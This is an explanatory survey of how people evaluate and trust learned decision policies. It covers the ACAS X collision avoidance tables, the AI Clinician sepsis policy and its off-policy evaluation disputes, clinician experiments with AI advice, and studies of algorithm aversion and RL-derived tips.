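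Machine-checked proofs in software and mathematics also separate producing a result from checking it. This works only if the result can be checked before anyone acts on it, and there is rarely time for that in the last seconds before a collision. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. If that person has no time to verify a decision, the whole policy has to be evaluated before the flight.

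### How ACAS X computes its advice

ACAS X, the intended successor to the collision avoidance system TCAS, replaces the older system's rules with a table that a computer works out in advance. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the older logic as difficult to modify. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that the table gives every possible advisory a score, called a Q-value, in every situation. The system issues the advisory with the highest score.

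If s is the current situation and a an advisory, the score is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

R is the immediate reward, which is negative for an alert and far more negative for a collision. P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the score of the best advisory a′ in that situation. The computer works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass each other, when the outcome is known. This method, called dynamic programming, is meant to produce the same kind of policy as RL, but engineers supply the probabilities in advance.

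Suppose the system receives a penalty of 1 point for an alert and 1,000 for a collision. Alerting now leaves a 0.1% chance of a collision, so the expected penalty is 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2. If the system waits, the other aircraft may turn away, and no alert will be needed. If the aircraft keeps coming, a late alert leaves a 1% chance of a collision, and the expected penalty is 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11. When there is a 10% chance that the aircraft keeps coming, the expected penalty for waiting is 1.1, which is less than 2, so the system stays silent. At 20%, it rises to 2.2 and the system alerts.

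Either choice can surprise a pilot. The first gives no warning as another aircraft approaches, and the second gives an alert that would have been unnecessary four times out of five. The system could avoid missed warnings by alerting more often, but the Flight Safety Foundation reports that a system that alerted pilots all the time might be perfectly safe and still be unsuitable for use. Holland and colleagues therefore tuned ACAS X to be acceptable in operation as well as safe.

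The scores also depend on how pilots respond to alerts. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note that earlier work had optimised the advice for a pilot who responds to every alert predictably. Real pilots may not, which can make the system less safe, so the paper extends the method to pilots who respond only with some probability. A designer who expects pilots to ignore strange alerts can include this in the calculation, but the resulting table may have to alert earlier.

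### Why approval needs simulated flights

Showing that such a table is safe through real flights would take too long. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives a rate of one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours for jet transports. By the rule of three, showing that a new system keeps the rate at least that low would take 300 million flight hours without a collision. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take about 34 years to log those hours.

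Developers have run billions of simulated flight hours to test ACAS X, according to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*. At the 2007 rate, a billion hours of ordinary traffic would contain only about ten collisions, too few to compare two versions of the system's decision table reliably. Engineers learn more from each simulated hour if they fill the simulator with close encounters. They can also rerun the same encounters with TCAS, with ACAS X and with no system at all.

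The simulator's assumptions can be wrong. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) lists noisy sensors and differences in how pilots behave and aircraft move among the reasons a robust system is hard to build. Test flights add almost nothing to the total hours, but they can reveal wrong assumptions. If pilots respond two seconds later than the simulator assumes, engineers can correct the assumption and repeat the simulated encounters.

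Because this evidence concerns the table as a whole, a reviewer can accept it without deciding whether an experienced pilot would have chosen each alert. The table can then serve as the written requirement for any later version of the system.

### What the proofs about ACAS Xu cover

To save memory, engineers compressed the table for ACAS Xu, the drone version, into neural networks that only approximate it. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full computation needs hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 MB of memory. A wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the one it is supposed to avoid.

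Reluplex checked early ACAS Xu networks against ten required properties. For example, a property might require the network to advise a right turn whenever an intruder is close on the left. Computing time grows exponentially with the network's size, so these proofs cover limited ranges of situations and do not establish that the network agrees with the table everywhere.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined whole encounters. The researchers tried to prove that the early networks were safe from every valid starting position, but found many near mid-air collisions, even assuming ideal sensors and manoeuvres. They also found failures at more extreme speeds than random simulation had found. The networks were already widely used to test verification methods, but proofs about single advisories had not ruled out these failures.

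Christensen and colleagues solve part of the problem by pairing the network with a small table of corrections. They compare the network's output with the original table at every entry and store the correct advice wherever the two differ. In operation, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. In their tests on simplified versions of ACAS X, the best networks matched the original table for at least 97% of entries. With the corrections added, they matched it for every entry. The combination was smaller than the original table by a factor of almost 1,000 for horizontal advice and more than 10 for vertical advice.

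This guarantee covers only the situations listed in the table, but real aircraft can be anywhere between them. The controller also reproduces any mistakes in the table. The full ACAS X tables may be up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones, so researchers still have to show that the method works at that scale.

A network trained directly by RL has no original table to compare it with. The 2022 study points to rounding off the network's inputs instead, so that it behaves like a large table, usually with a small loss of performance. Engineers can then check whether any of the resulting cases leads to a collision, without knowing the correct advisory for each. But the number of cases grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each input had ten possible values, the simplified horizontal system, with seven inputs, would have ten million cases, and a power grid controller with 100 inputs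 would have 10¹⁰⁰.

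## Intensive care: doctors and the AI Clinician for sepsis

Developers could test ACAS X on billions of simulated flight hours, but doctors who treat sepsis have no simulator of comparable quality. Researchers have instead used the records of tens of thousands of earlier patients to learn treatment policies, and then to estimate how many patients would survive under them. Whether a doctor has good reason to follow one of these policies depends largely on how reliable those estimates are.

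### A treatment made of many decisions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Besides fighting the infection, doctors must keep the patient's blood pressure high enough to supply the organs with blood. They can do this with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels.

In the traditional approach described in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors give fluid until it no longer helps, usually at least 30 ml per kilogram of body weight, and start vasopressors if blood pressure is still too low. They usually aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. But no single target suits every patient, and doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors. In septic shock, when fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, more than 40% of patients die in hospital.

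Each decision affects the next. Extra fluid may raise a patient's blood pressure at noon but build up in the body and damage the organs days later. A doctor who judges the decision to give it by the next reading will approve of it, even if it lowers the patient's chance of survival. RL suits such problems because it can reward the final outcome instead of the next reading.

### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

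In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied RL to 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a teaching hospital in Boston. They took up to 72 hours of each patient's record and divided it into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 clusters, and each cluster became a state.

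The researchers divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, from none to very high, giving 25 possible combinations. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, so a late death counted almost as much as an early one.

The AI Clinician never treated anyone while it learned. The researchers counted how often patients had moved from one state to another after each combination of doses, and turned these counts into probabilities. They then calculated which combination of doses led to the highest expected reward in each state. The calculation resembles the one behind ACAS X, but its probabilities came from hospital records.

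The resulting policy is a table with 750 rows, each listing one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. A doctor could look up any row but would not find a reason for the choice there, because the choice depends on the outcomes of many earlier patients. On average, the policy recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors give. In a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 units across the United States, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with the 30% they would have received under the policy.

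For safety, the researchers limited the policy to treatments that doctors had chosen fairly often in a given state, and excluded any transition seen fewer than five times. A similar limit would have stopped AlphaGo from playing move 37, because human experts would rarely have chosen it.

### Estimating survival from other people's patients

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from the results of patients treated under a different one. The most common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. A patient's weight is the product, over all decisions, of

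(probability that the new policy chooses this treatment) / (probability that doctors choose it).

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state. Doctors give 80 of them fluids, and 60 of these survive. They give the other 20 a vasopressor, and 16 survive. The new policy would give everyone the vasopressor. The patients who received fluids get a weight of 0 / 0.8 = 0, and those who received the vasopressor get 1 / 0.2 = 5, so the 20 vasopressor patients represent all 100. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is 16 × 5 / 100 = 80%, compared with 76% under the doctors.

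Suppose each patient needs two such decisions, with the same probabilities each time. Only about four of the 100 patients receive the vasopressor twice, and each has a weight of 25. If one of them dies instead of surviving, the estimate falls by 25 percentage points. If the new policy recommended fluids both times, about 64 patients would match it, and one death would change the estimate by only 1.6 points. An estimate for unusual advice therefore uses data from far fewer patients than one for common advice.

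The number of matching patients also shrinks with every further decision. If doctors agree with the policy on a share p of decisions, independently each time, a share pⁿ of patients will match it on all n. This is the same formula as for the length of a clean run. For 3,855 patients with 13 decisions each, it gives:

| Decisions on which doctors agree with the policy | Patients who match it throughout |
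|---|---|
| 90% | about 980 |
| 80% | about 210 |
| 70% | about 37 |
| 50% | probably none |

The group size and the number of decisions come from *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which tested a sepsis policy much like the AI Clinician. On average, the doctors' treatment matched the policy throughout for only 25 of the 3,855 patients. Those patients' stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

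Larger databases have not solved this problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated RL policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke. Its test group had 44,894 patients, but after weighting, one estimate was only as reliable as if it had come from about 94. A common rule of thumb is that this number should be at least 10% of the group, or about 4,500 patients.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of exactly zero by assuming that the AI Clinician follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and picks something else the other 1%. Every patient then has some weight, but a single disagreement still reduces it by a factor of about 2,400 if the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 combinations.

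The weights can also be wrong, because researchers have to estimate the probability that a doctor would choose a treatment. If the true probability is 4% and the estimate is 2%, the patient's weight doubles, and five such errors in a row multiply it by 32. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that such errors can make the results highly inaccurate, even in a simple simulated task.

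Finally, the method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. Suppose doctors give fluids early to patients who look very ill, and many of these patients die. If the records don't show how ill they looked, early fluids will seem harmful. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that RL from such records will be most reliable for refining what doctors already do, and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

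### How strong the AI Clinician's results were

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the policy, picked the one with the best guaranteed performance on held-out patients from Boston, and tested it on the second database. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Ignoring the discount, a value of V corresponds to a death rate of (100 − V) / 200, or roughly 8% for the policy and 22% for the doctors. The actual death rate in that database was 16.4%, and the discount accounts for much of the gap between that figure and 22%. According to the same article, attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce deaths from sepsis with new treatments had all failed. Preventing more than half of these deaths by changing only the doses of existing treatments would be extraordinary, so the estimate needs strong support.

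As a second piece of evidence, the article reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations and rose as the doses moved further away in either direction. A few months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues had found the same U-shaped curve for their own sepsis policy and for two obviously bad ones, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so almost any policy that recommends moderate doses will appear to differ most from the doses given to patients who die.

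Komorowski and Faisal, two of the AI Clinician's developers, co-authored Gottesman's paper, so they knew about these problems. The paper also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so an algorithm with no data on untreated ones may rate doing nothing as the better option. The method also did not always produce the same policy. When the researchers repeated the clustering from different random starting points, using 100 states, the new policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatments.

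### The dispute with Jeter and colleagues

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out an odd result in the AI Clinician article, where a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They attributed this to importance sampling, which in their view leaves difficult patients out of a policy's score when the policy recommends different treatment from what their doctors gave.

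Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the estimate for the no-drug policy discards every patient who received a drug, so only the healthiest remain. They argued that this cannot explain the AI Clinician's own score, since the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This rules out one bias, but they also conceded that the estimator can rank a policy that would kill patients above the doctors' treatment. A high score from the same estimator is therefore weak evidence for any other policy.

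Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the AI Clinician. Their version recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours. The reply rightly objected that this version was a different model, built on a small fraction of the original data, and that one chart proves little. Their version also used one-hour steps. A related criticism does apply to the original, which used four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The record for that step may then show a normal average pressure together with a vasopressor, so an algorithm could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse.

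The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the AI Clinician to earn some reward for keeping blood pressure normal. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments that improve short-term measures have sometimes worsened survival in trials, and that experienced doctors warn junior ones against "making the numbers look good". Their reply applies Sutton and Barto's advice about chess programs to patients. It is a good reason to reward survival, but rewarding only survival leaves doctors without any early sign of whether the policy is working.

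As evidence of caution, the reply reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the treatment the AI Clinician recommends. In the other 237 states, at most one doctor in 20 had. If a policy recommends such a treatment twice in a row, only about one patient in 400 will have received both, and that patient's record will carry a weight of about 400. The records therefore provide the least evidence about the advice that differs most from normal practice, which might also be the most valuable advice. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

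### Testing for known dangers

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues worked with clinical experts to describe four decisions that are probably dangerous. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, then counted how often doctors had made these decisions in the Boston records.

| Dangerous decision | Times a patient was at risk | Share in which doctors made it |
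|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Doctors made these dangerous decisions a total of 21,489 times in 984,269 steps. The AI Clinician would have made 20,079, about 7% fewer. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision, which reduced the number to 18,929, about 12% fewer than the doctors made. Unlike the limits on BCOOLER's cooling settings, a penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it.

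This test avoids most of the problems of off-policy evaluation because it compares recommendations with a list instead of estimating who would have survived. But like the expert tests of BCOOLER, it can only catch errors that experts already know about. It may also be unfair to the doctors, some of whom probably had reasons that the records don't show, such as keeping a patient's blood pressure high after a brain haemorrhage. And some patients with untreated low blood pressure may have been dying, although the researchers tried to exclude them.

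Festor and colleagues also repeated the off-policy evaluation, which gave the original AI Clinician a value of 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If the scale still ran from −100 to +100, these values would mean that almost nobody dies under the original policy and that half of the doctors' patients die. About a fifth of the Boston patients actually died within 90 days.

### Doctors who followed half of the advice

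Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, built a display for the AI Clinician's recommendations and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they used it on real patients' records. Some always ignored the advice, and some always accepted at least part of it. Others considered each recommendation as a whole and either followed or overrode it. The rest negotiated, following some parts of a recommendation and rejecting, adjusting or delaying others.

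Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the system and in their own decisions, but did not seem to affect how often they agreed with it. In the MAHALO experiments, more transparency likewise did not raise air traffic controllers' agreement overall.

A doctor who follows only part of the AI Clinician's advice can end up giving a treatment that neither the doctor nor the system would have recommended. The AI Clinician tends to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor. A doctor who accepts the lower dose of fluid but doesn't want to start a vasopressor may give the patient too little of both. A doctor who follows more of the advice on some days than on others is also using a policy that nobody has evaluated.

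### Advice that changed doses without winning approval

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much advice changes the doses doctors prescribe. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses for 16 patients each. For each patient, they saw either no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a list of the variables that had influenced it most.

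| Information shown | Average change in fluid dose | Average change in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 ml/hour | 0.04 µg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation | 90 ml/hour | 0.05 µg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 ml/hour | 0.05 µg/kg/min |

The changes are relative to doctors who saw no advice and include shifts in either direction. They were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for colleagues' doses. The AI's recommendations and the colleagues' doses differed in size, so these results do not prove that doctors trust AI more than their colleagues.

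Adding the explanation made no measurable difference. Some doctors said the variables it listed did not seem medically plausible. When a policy uses a pattern doctors don't know about, an accurate explanation will often look wrong to them, so it may be least convincing for the most original advice.

Senior doctors later rated their likelihood of using such a system at an average of 2.16 out of 5, and doctors in training rated theirs at 2.55. Yet the advice had changed their prescriptions, and doctors with a better opinion of AI did not follow it significantly more closely. This result fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. A hospital that surveyed its staff would probably underestimate how much the system influenced them.

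### Safe and unsafe advice

An AI's influence on doctors is harmful if its advice is bad, so later experiments tested whether doctors notice bad advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking to study how physicians respond to safe and unsafe recommendations with explanations (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*). In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but attributed them to a fictitious AI system. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses. There were four kinds of explanation, including how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives and which past patients had influenced it most.

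Physicians stopped the unsafe recommendations more often than the safe ones, but they did not stop all of them. They did not pay more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, so the explanations probably did little to help them catch it. The researchers acknowledge that their cautious definition of "unsafe" may have made the bad advice easier to spot than it would be in practice. A doctor's approval is therefore a useful but insufficient check on a policy.

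### Doctors who improved on bad advice

In a larger experiment, doctors did better than the advice they received. The experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), used a system that does not learn by RL. The system finds the 100 most similar situations in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. But the researchers evaluated it with importance sampling, the same method Komorowski and colleagues had used for the AI Clinician.

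Across 6,928 patients, the AI Clinician's recommendations scored significantly better overall than the doctors' decisions. But in complex cases, where the plausible treatments differed widely or many of the patient's readings were abnormal, the advantage disappeared and the system's estimated value fell slightly below the doctors'. The average score hid this weakness, much as KataGo's winning record hid its trouble with rings of stones.

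The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment for each case, and the researchers called the top-rated ones optimal. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, but the improvement was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time.

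Physicians often responded to the bad advice by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one, for instance one with the same amount of fluid but a different use of vasopressors. Several wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Other participants saw a list of options to consider or avoid. The researchers had expected this format to leave them more independent, but these participants did no better than physicians without advice.

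In these cases, a hospital that let the system prescribe on its own would have got worse decisions than one that kept its doctors in charge, so refusing to delegate was not part of the trust gap. But specialists who rate treatments by current knowledge would mark down a treatment that was better than they realized, as AlphaGo's move 37 was in Go. The experiment could therefore show that the system's advice was worse than expert opinion, but not that it was better.

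Doctors may also most want help with complex cases. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians were sceptical of AI advice on routine steps, such as the first dose of fluid, but more open to it for choosing vasopressors and managing fluids later on. Five people are too few to generalise from, but if other doctors share their view, they will turn to these systems for the decisions where past records are least helpful.

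### A policy for one drug

Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin. OVISS, an RL study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2025, addressed the narrower question of when to add it. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy recommended starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, whereas doctors had waited until 0.37. For a patient who weighs 80 kg, that is 16 micrograms a minute instead of about 30. Current guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is between 0.25 and 0.50 µg/kg/min.

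This advice is unconventional, but doctors in an earlier randomised trial, VANISH, started vasopressin at a median of about 0.16. Because doctors have already tried what OVISS recommends on many patients, its estimate is more reliable than one for a treatment hardly anyone has received.

OVISS's estimated benefit is still surprisingly large. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to judging such studies, compares it with randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Together, those trials put the risk of death at 0.95 times the risk without the drugs (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), which does not establish that the drugs save lives. The guide therefore recommends caution about OVISS's larger estimate. It adds that timing may matter, so trials that started the drugs late could have missed a real benefit.

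A randomised trial can test early vasopressin without asking anyone to trust a learned policy, much as backgammon players tested TD-Gammon's opening. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a trial in which hospitals start vasopressin either early, at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1, or late, at 0.4. Doctors may depart from the assigned threshold if they think a patient needs it. But VASSPR compares two fixed thresholds, while the OVISS policy adapts the timing to the patient. If patients do better with early vasopressin, that will support the policy's tendency to start the drug early, but it won't show that the policy picks the right moment for each person.

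Such results take far longer to collect than in backgammon. If 40% of patients die and a better policy would reduce this to 38%, the same ratio (0.95) as in the earlier trials, researchers would need about 9,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the policy were bad, more patients would also die during the trial.

### From records to the bedside

When the AI Clinician article appeared, Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the team planned to try the system in British hospitals and was seeking to commercialise it. Five years later, Nagendran and colleagues wrote that a prospective evaluation, which uses new patients instead of old records, was ongoing. In 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concluded that most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment still came from past records. According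 to the review, it is appropriate for such systems to support doctors' decisions, but unsupervised use would require stronger evidence.

Better evidence might not be enough to persuade doctors. Nagendran and colleagues asked their 86 participants how much different kinds of evidence would matter to their use of an AI system. On a scale from 1 to 5, randomised trials scored 3.33 and studies of past records scored 3.01. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than one might expect, given how much more a trial can show.

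## Shop staff and kitchen managers who were given algorithmic advice

Nobody knew which doses were best for the patients in the sepsis experiments, so it was often unclear whether a doctor who refused advice had made a mistake. Psychologists and business researchers have used simpler tasks, such as predicting students' results or running a virtual kitchen, in which they can calculate what people lose by refusing good advice. They have also compared people who could see how an algorithm worked with people who could not, which can test whether people refuse advice because they don't understand it.

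### Losing confidence after a few mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play the part of a business school admissions officer. Participants saw eight facts about each real former student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had built a statistical model to predict the same rankings from the same facts.

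In a practice stage, one group saw the model's predictions and the true results for 15 students, another made its own predictions and saw the results, and a third did both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then had to bet on either the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, with a $1 bonus for each prediction within five points of the truth.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. The same thing happened when other participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and when people had to choose between the model and another participant, so a preference for one's own judgment cannot be the whole explanation. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of predictions in the practice stage, and the model did better for 83% of them, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

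Opacity cannot explain this difference, because no participant saw the model's formula. All participants knew only that analysts had built a sophisticated model from data on past students. The groups differed in whether they had seen the model make mistakes.

The model's average bonus was $1.78 out of a possible $10, so its predictions came within five points of the truth only about 18% of the time, compared with about 14% for people. Over 15 practice predictions, the model would be that close fewer than three times and the participant about twice, so counting close predictions would have taught participants little about which was better. But in the airline task, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and seeing the model's results still made them less willing to use it.

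Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the first experiment, participants who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Those who had seen only their own results rated their confidence in their own predictions at 2.47, compared with 2.70 in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

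Researchers can measure this gap in trust. Betting on themselves cost participants an average of 40 cents, which may have been too little for them to think hard about. A similar reaction could be expensive for the owner of an RL system whose worthwhile risks sometimes fail.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They describe the earlier evidence as mixed. In earlier studies, people relied on friends more than on recommender systems when choosing books, films and jokes. People who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer.

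The two findings are compatible. In the first experiment of Dietvorst and colleagues, the control group had more confidence in the model than in themselves before seeing any results. People may therefore start out favouring an algorithm, at least for a numerical question, and turn against it once they see it fail. Preferring a friend's advice about films is different, because the friend may know more about one's taste.

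Seeing results can also increase trust. *Will We Trust What We Don’t Understand?* describes an experiment in which showing people the outcomes of an AI system's predictions had a larger and more consistent effect on trust than making the system interpretable, which did not reliably improve it. The effect of seeing a system's record may depend on what people expected. A model that is wrong more than four times out of five will disappoint anyone who expected a sophisticated tool to usually be right, even if nobody could do much better. An operator who sees a policy's record therefore also needs to know how well the alternatives perform.

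### A formula that shop staff understood and overruled

Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. In a field experiment, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) gave these employees advice from two algorithms (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). Each algorithm advised on half of the decisions, as Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. The interpretable one was a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. The other was a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays.

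The first algorithm is a fixed formula and the second could be an ordinary forecasting model trained on past sales, so neither has to be an RL system. The experiment is relevant here because it compared advice that people could work out for themselves with advice that they could not.

Suppose the formula weights last week's sales at 50% and the two weeks before it at 30% and 20%. If a shop sold 2 handbags last week and 10 in each of the earlier weeks, the average is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. An allocator can see that last week's sales lowered the average, decide that bad weather kept customers away, and send 10 handbags instead. If the machine learning model also gives 6, the allocator can't pick out a single number behind that result to dispute.

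Allocators accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations and got better results with it. DeStefano and colleagues say the two models performed about equally well, so the difference apparently came from how the allocators used the advice. According to Brown, overruling the formula led to more frequent stockouts and lower sales.

The researchers interviewed 14 employees, ten of them decision makers, to find out why. They call the first reason "overconfident troubleshooting". When the formula recommended something surprising, allocators invented an explanation for how its inputs led to its output, believed they had found the fault, and overruled the recommendation. Air traffic controllers in the MAHALO experiments likewise sometimes agreed less with advice when a fuller display let them compare it with their own preferences.

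The second reason is social proof, the tendency of people to follow others when they are unsure. The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model. They could not check its reasoning, but people with the same experience had found it acceptable.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of opacity, because the opaque model also had more information and the support of colleagues. An allocator who knew that a holiday was coming had a good reason to correct a formula that ignored holidays, even if these corrections did more harm than good on average. Some allocators may also have thought a three-week average was too crude. Brown reports the researchers' view that opacity and the colleagues' involvement worked together. Allocators might have treated an opaque model from an unknown supplier differently.

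Still, these employees accepted advice more readily from a model they could not understand than from a formula they could, so opacity does not always lead to refusal. Their acceptance is weak evidence that the model's advice was better, because if it had been worse than the formula's, they would have found it just as hard to question and the same colleagues would have vouched for it.

### How to turn a learned policy into a tip

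*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) used RL to find a single piece of advice that people could apply throughout a task, whereas the allocators judged complete recommendations one at a time. Participants managed a virtual kitchen that had to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger required chopping the meat, cooking it and plating it, in that order. The chef was good at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server was the opposite, and the sous-chef was average at everything. Participants could learn how fast each worker was only by assigning jobs.

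A free worker may be poorly suited to the jobs available. If cooking is the only job available, the player can give it to the slow server or leave the server idle until a burger is ready to plate. Either choice affects what is possible several steps later, so players cannot easily tell which decision caused a good or bad result.

Bastani and colleagues first recorded how people played without advice. They then considered rules of the form "in situations like this, do that". As in the ACAS X calculation, Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in situation s and choosing perfectly afterwards. The value of a tip is

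Σ [Q(s, the tip's action) − Q(s, the player's action)],

summed over the recorded situations s in which the tip applies. Suppose one tip would change 40 recorded actions and save 0.1 steps each time, while another would change five actions and save 2 steps each time. The first is worth 4 steps and the second 10, so the algorithm picks the second.

This calculation treats the recorded situations as fixed, although a player who follows the tip will reach different ones. Bastani and colleagues report that this shift was not substantial in practice. The calculation also assumes perfect play afterwards, so a player who later makes ordinary mistakes may gain much less from the tip than the formula predicts.

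### What the tips did

In the easier version of the game, 1,317 online workers played three rounds with all three kitchen workers. The learned tip was "Chef should never plate". In the last round, 35% of the players who saw it finished in the minimum of 20 steps, compared with 24% of those who got no tip.

Another 1,011 people played a harder version in which the chef left after two rounds, and they had to run the kitchen with the sous-chef and the server for four more. The researchers divided them at random into four groups.

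| Tip after the chef left | Where the tip came from | Average result in the last round | Players with a perfect last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | under 1% |
| "Server should cook twice" | The RL method | Best of the four groups | 19% |
| "Server should cook once" | Earlier players' most frequent choice | Better than no tip | under 1% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" | A simple comparison of human and optimal play | Worse than no tip | under 1% |

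Players with the learned tip did as well in their first round without the chef as players without a tip did in their fourth. They also picked up parts of the best strategy that nobody had told them, such as having the server chop once.

A true statement about a good policy can mislead the person who receives it. The tip about plating also describes something the best strategy does, but it made players perform worse. It concerns the end of the game, when it is too late to improve much, and draws attention away from cooking, which is the bottleneck.

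The earlier players had chosen their tip from a list of 13 or 14 that included the learned one. Although they had played the game, more of them picked the wrong tip than the learned one. If a manager had asked them to approve the learned tip before anyone used it, they might well have rejected it.

### Why players ignored advice they could read

Lee and Sinchaisri report in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* that only 24–48% of players followed the learned tip, compared with 83–88% for the tip from earlier players. Players could read the tip in a second. The researchers did not tell them where it came from, so, unlike the air traffic controllers tested for source bias, they had no reason to reject it as a machine's advice.

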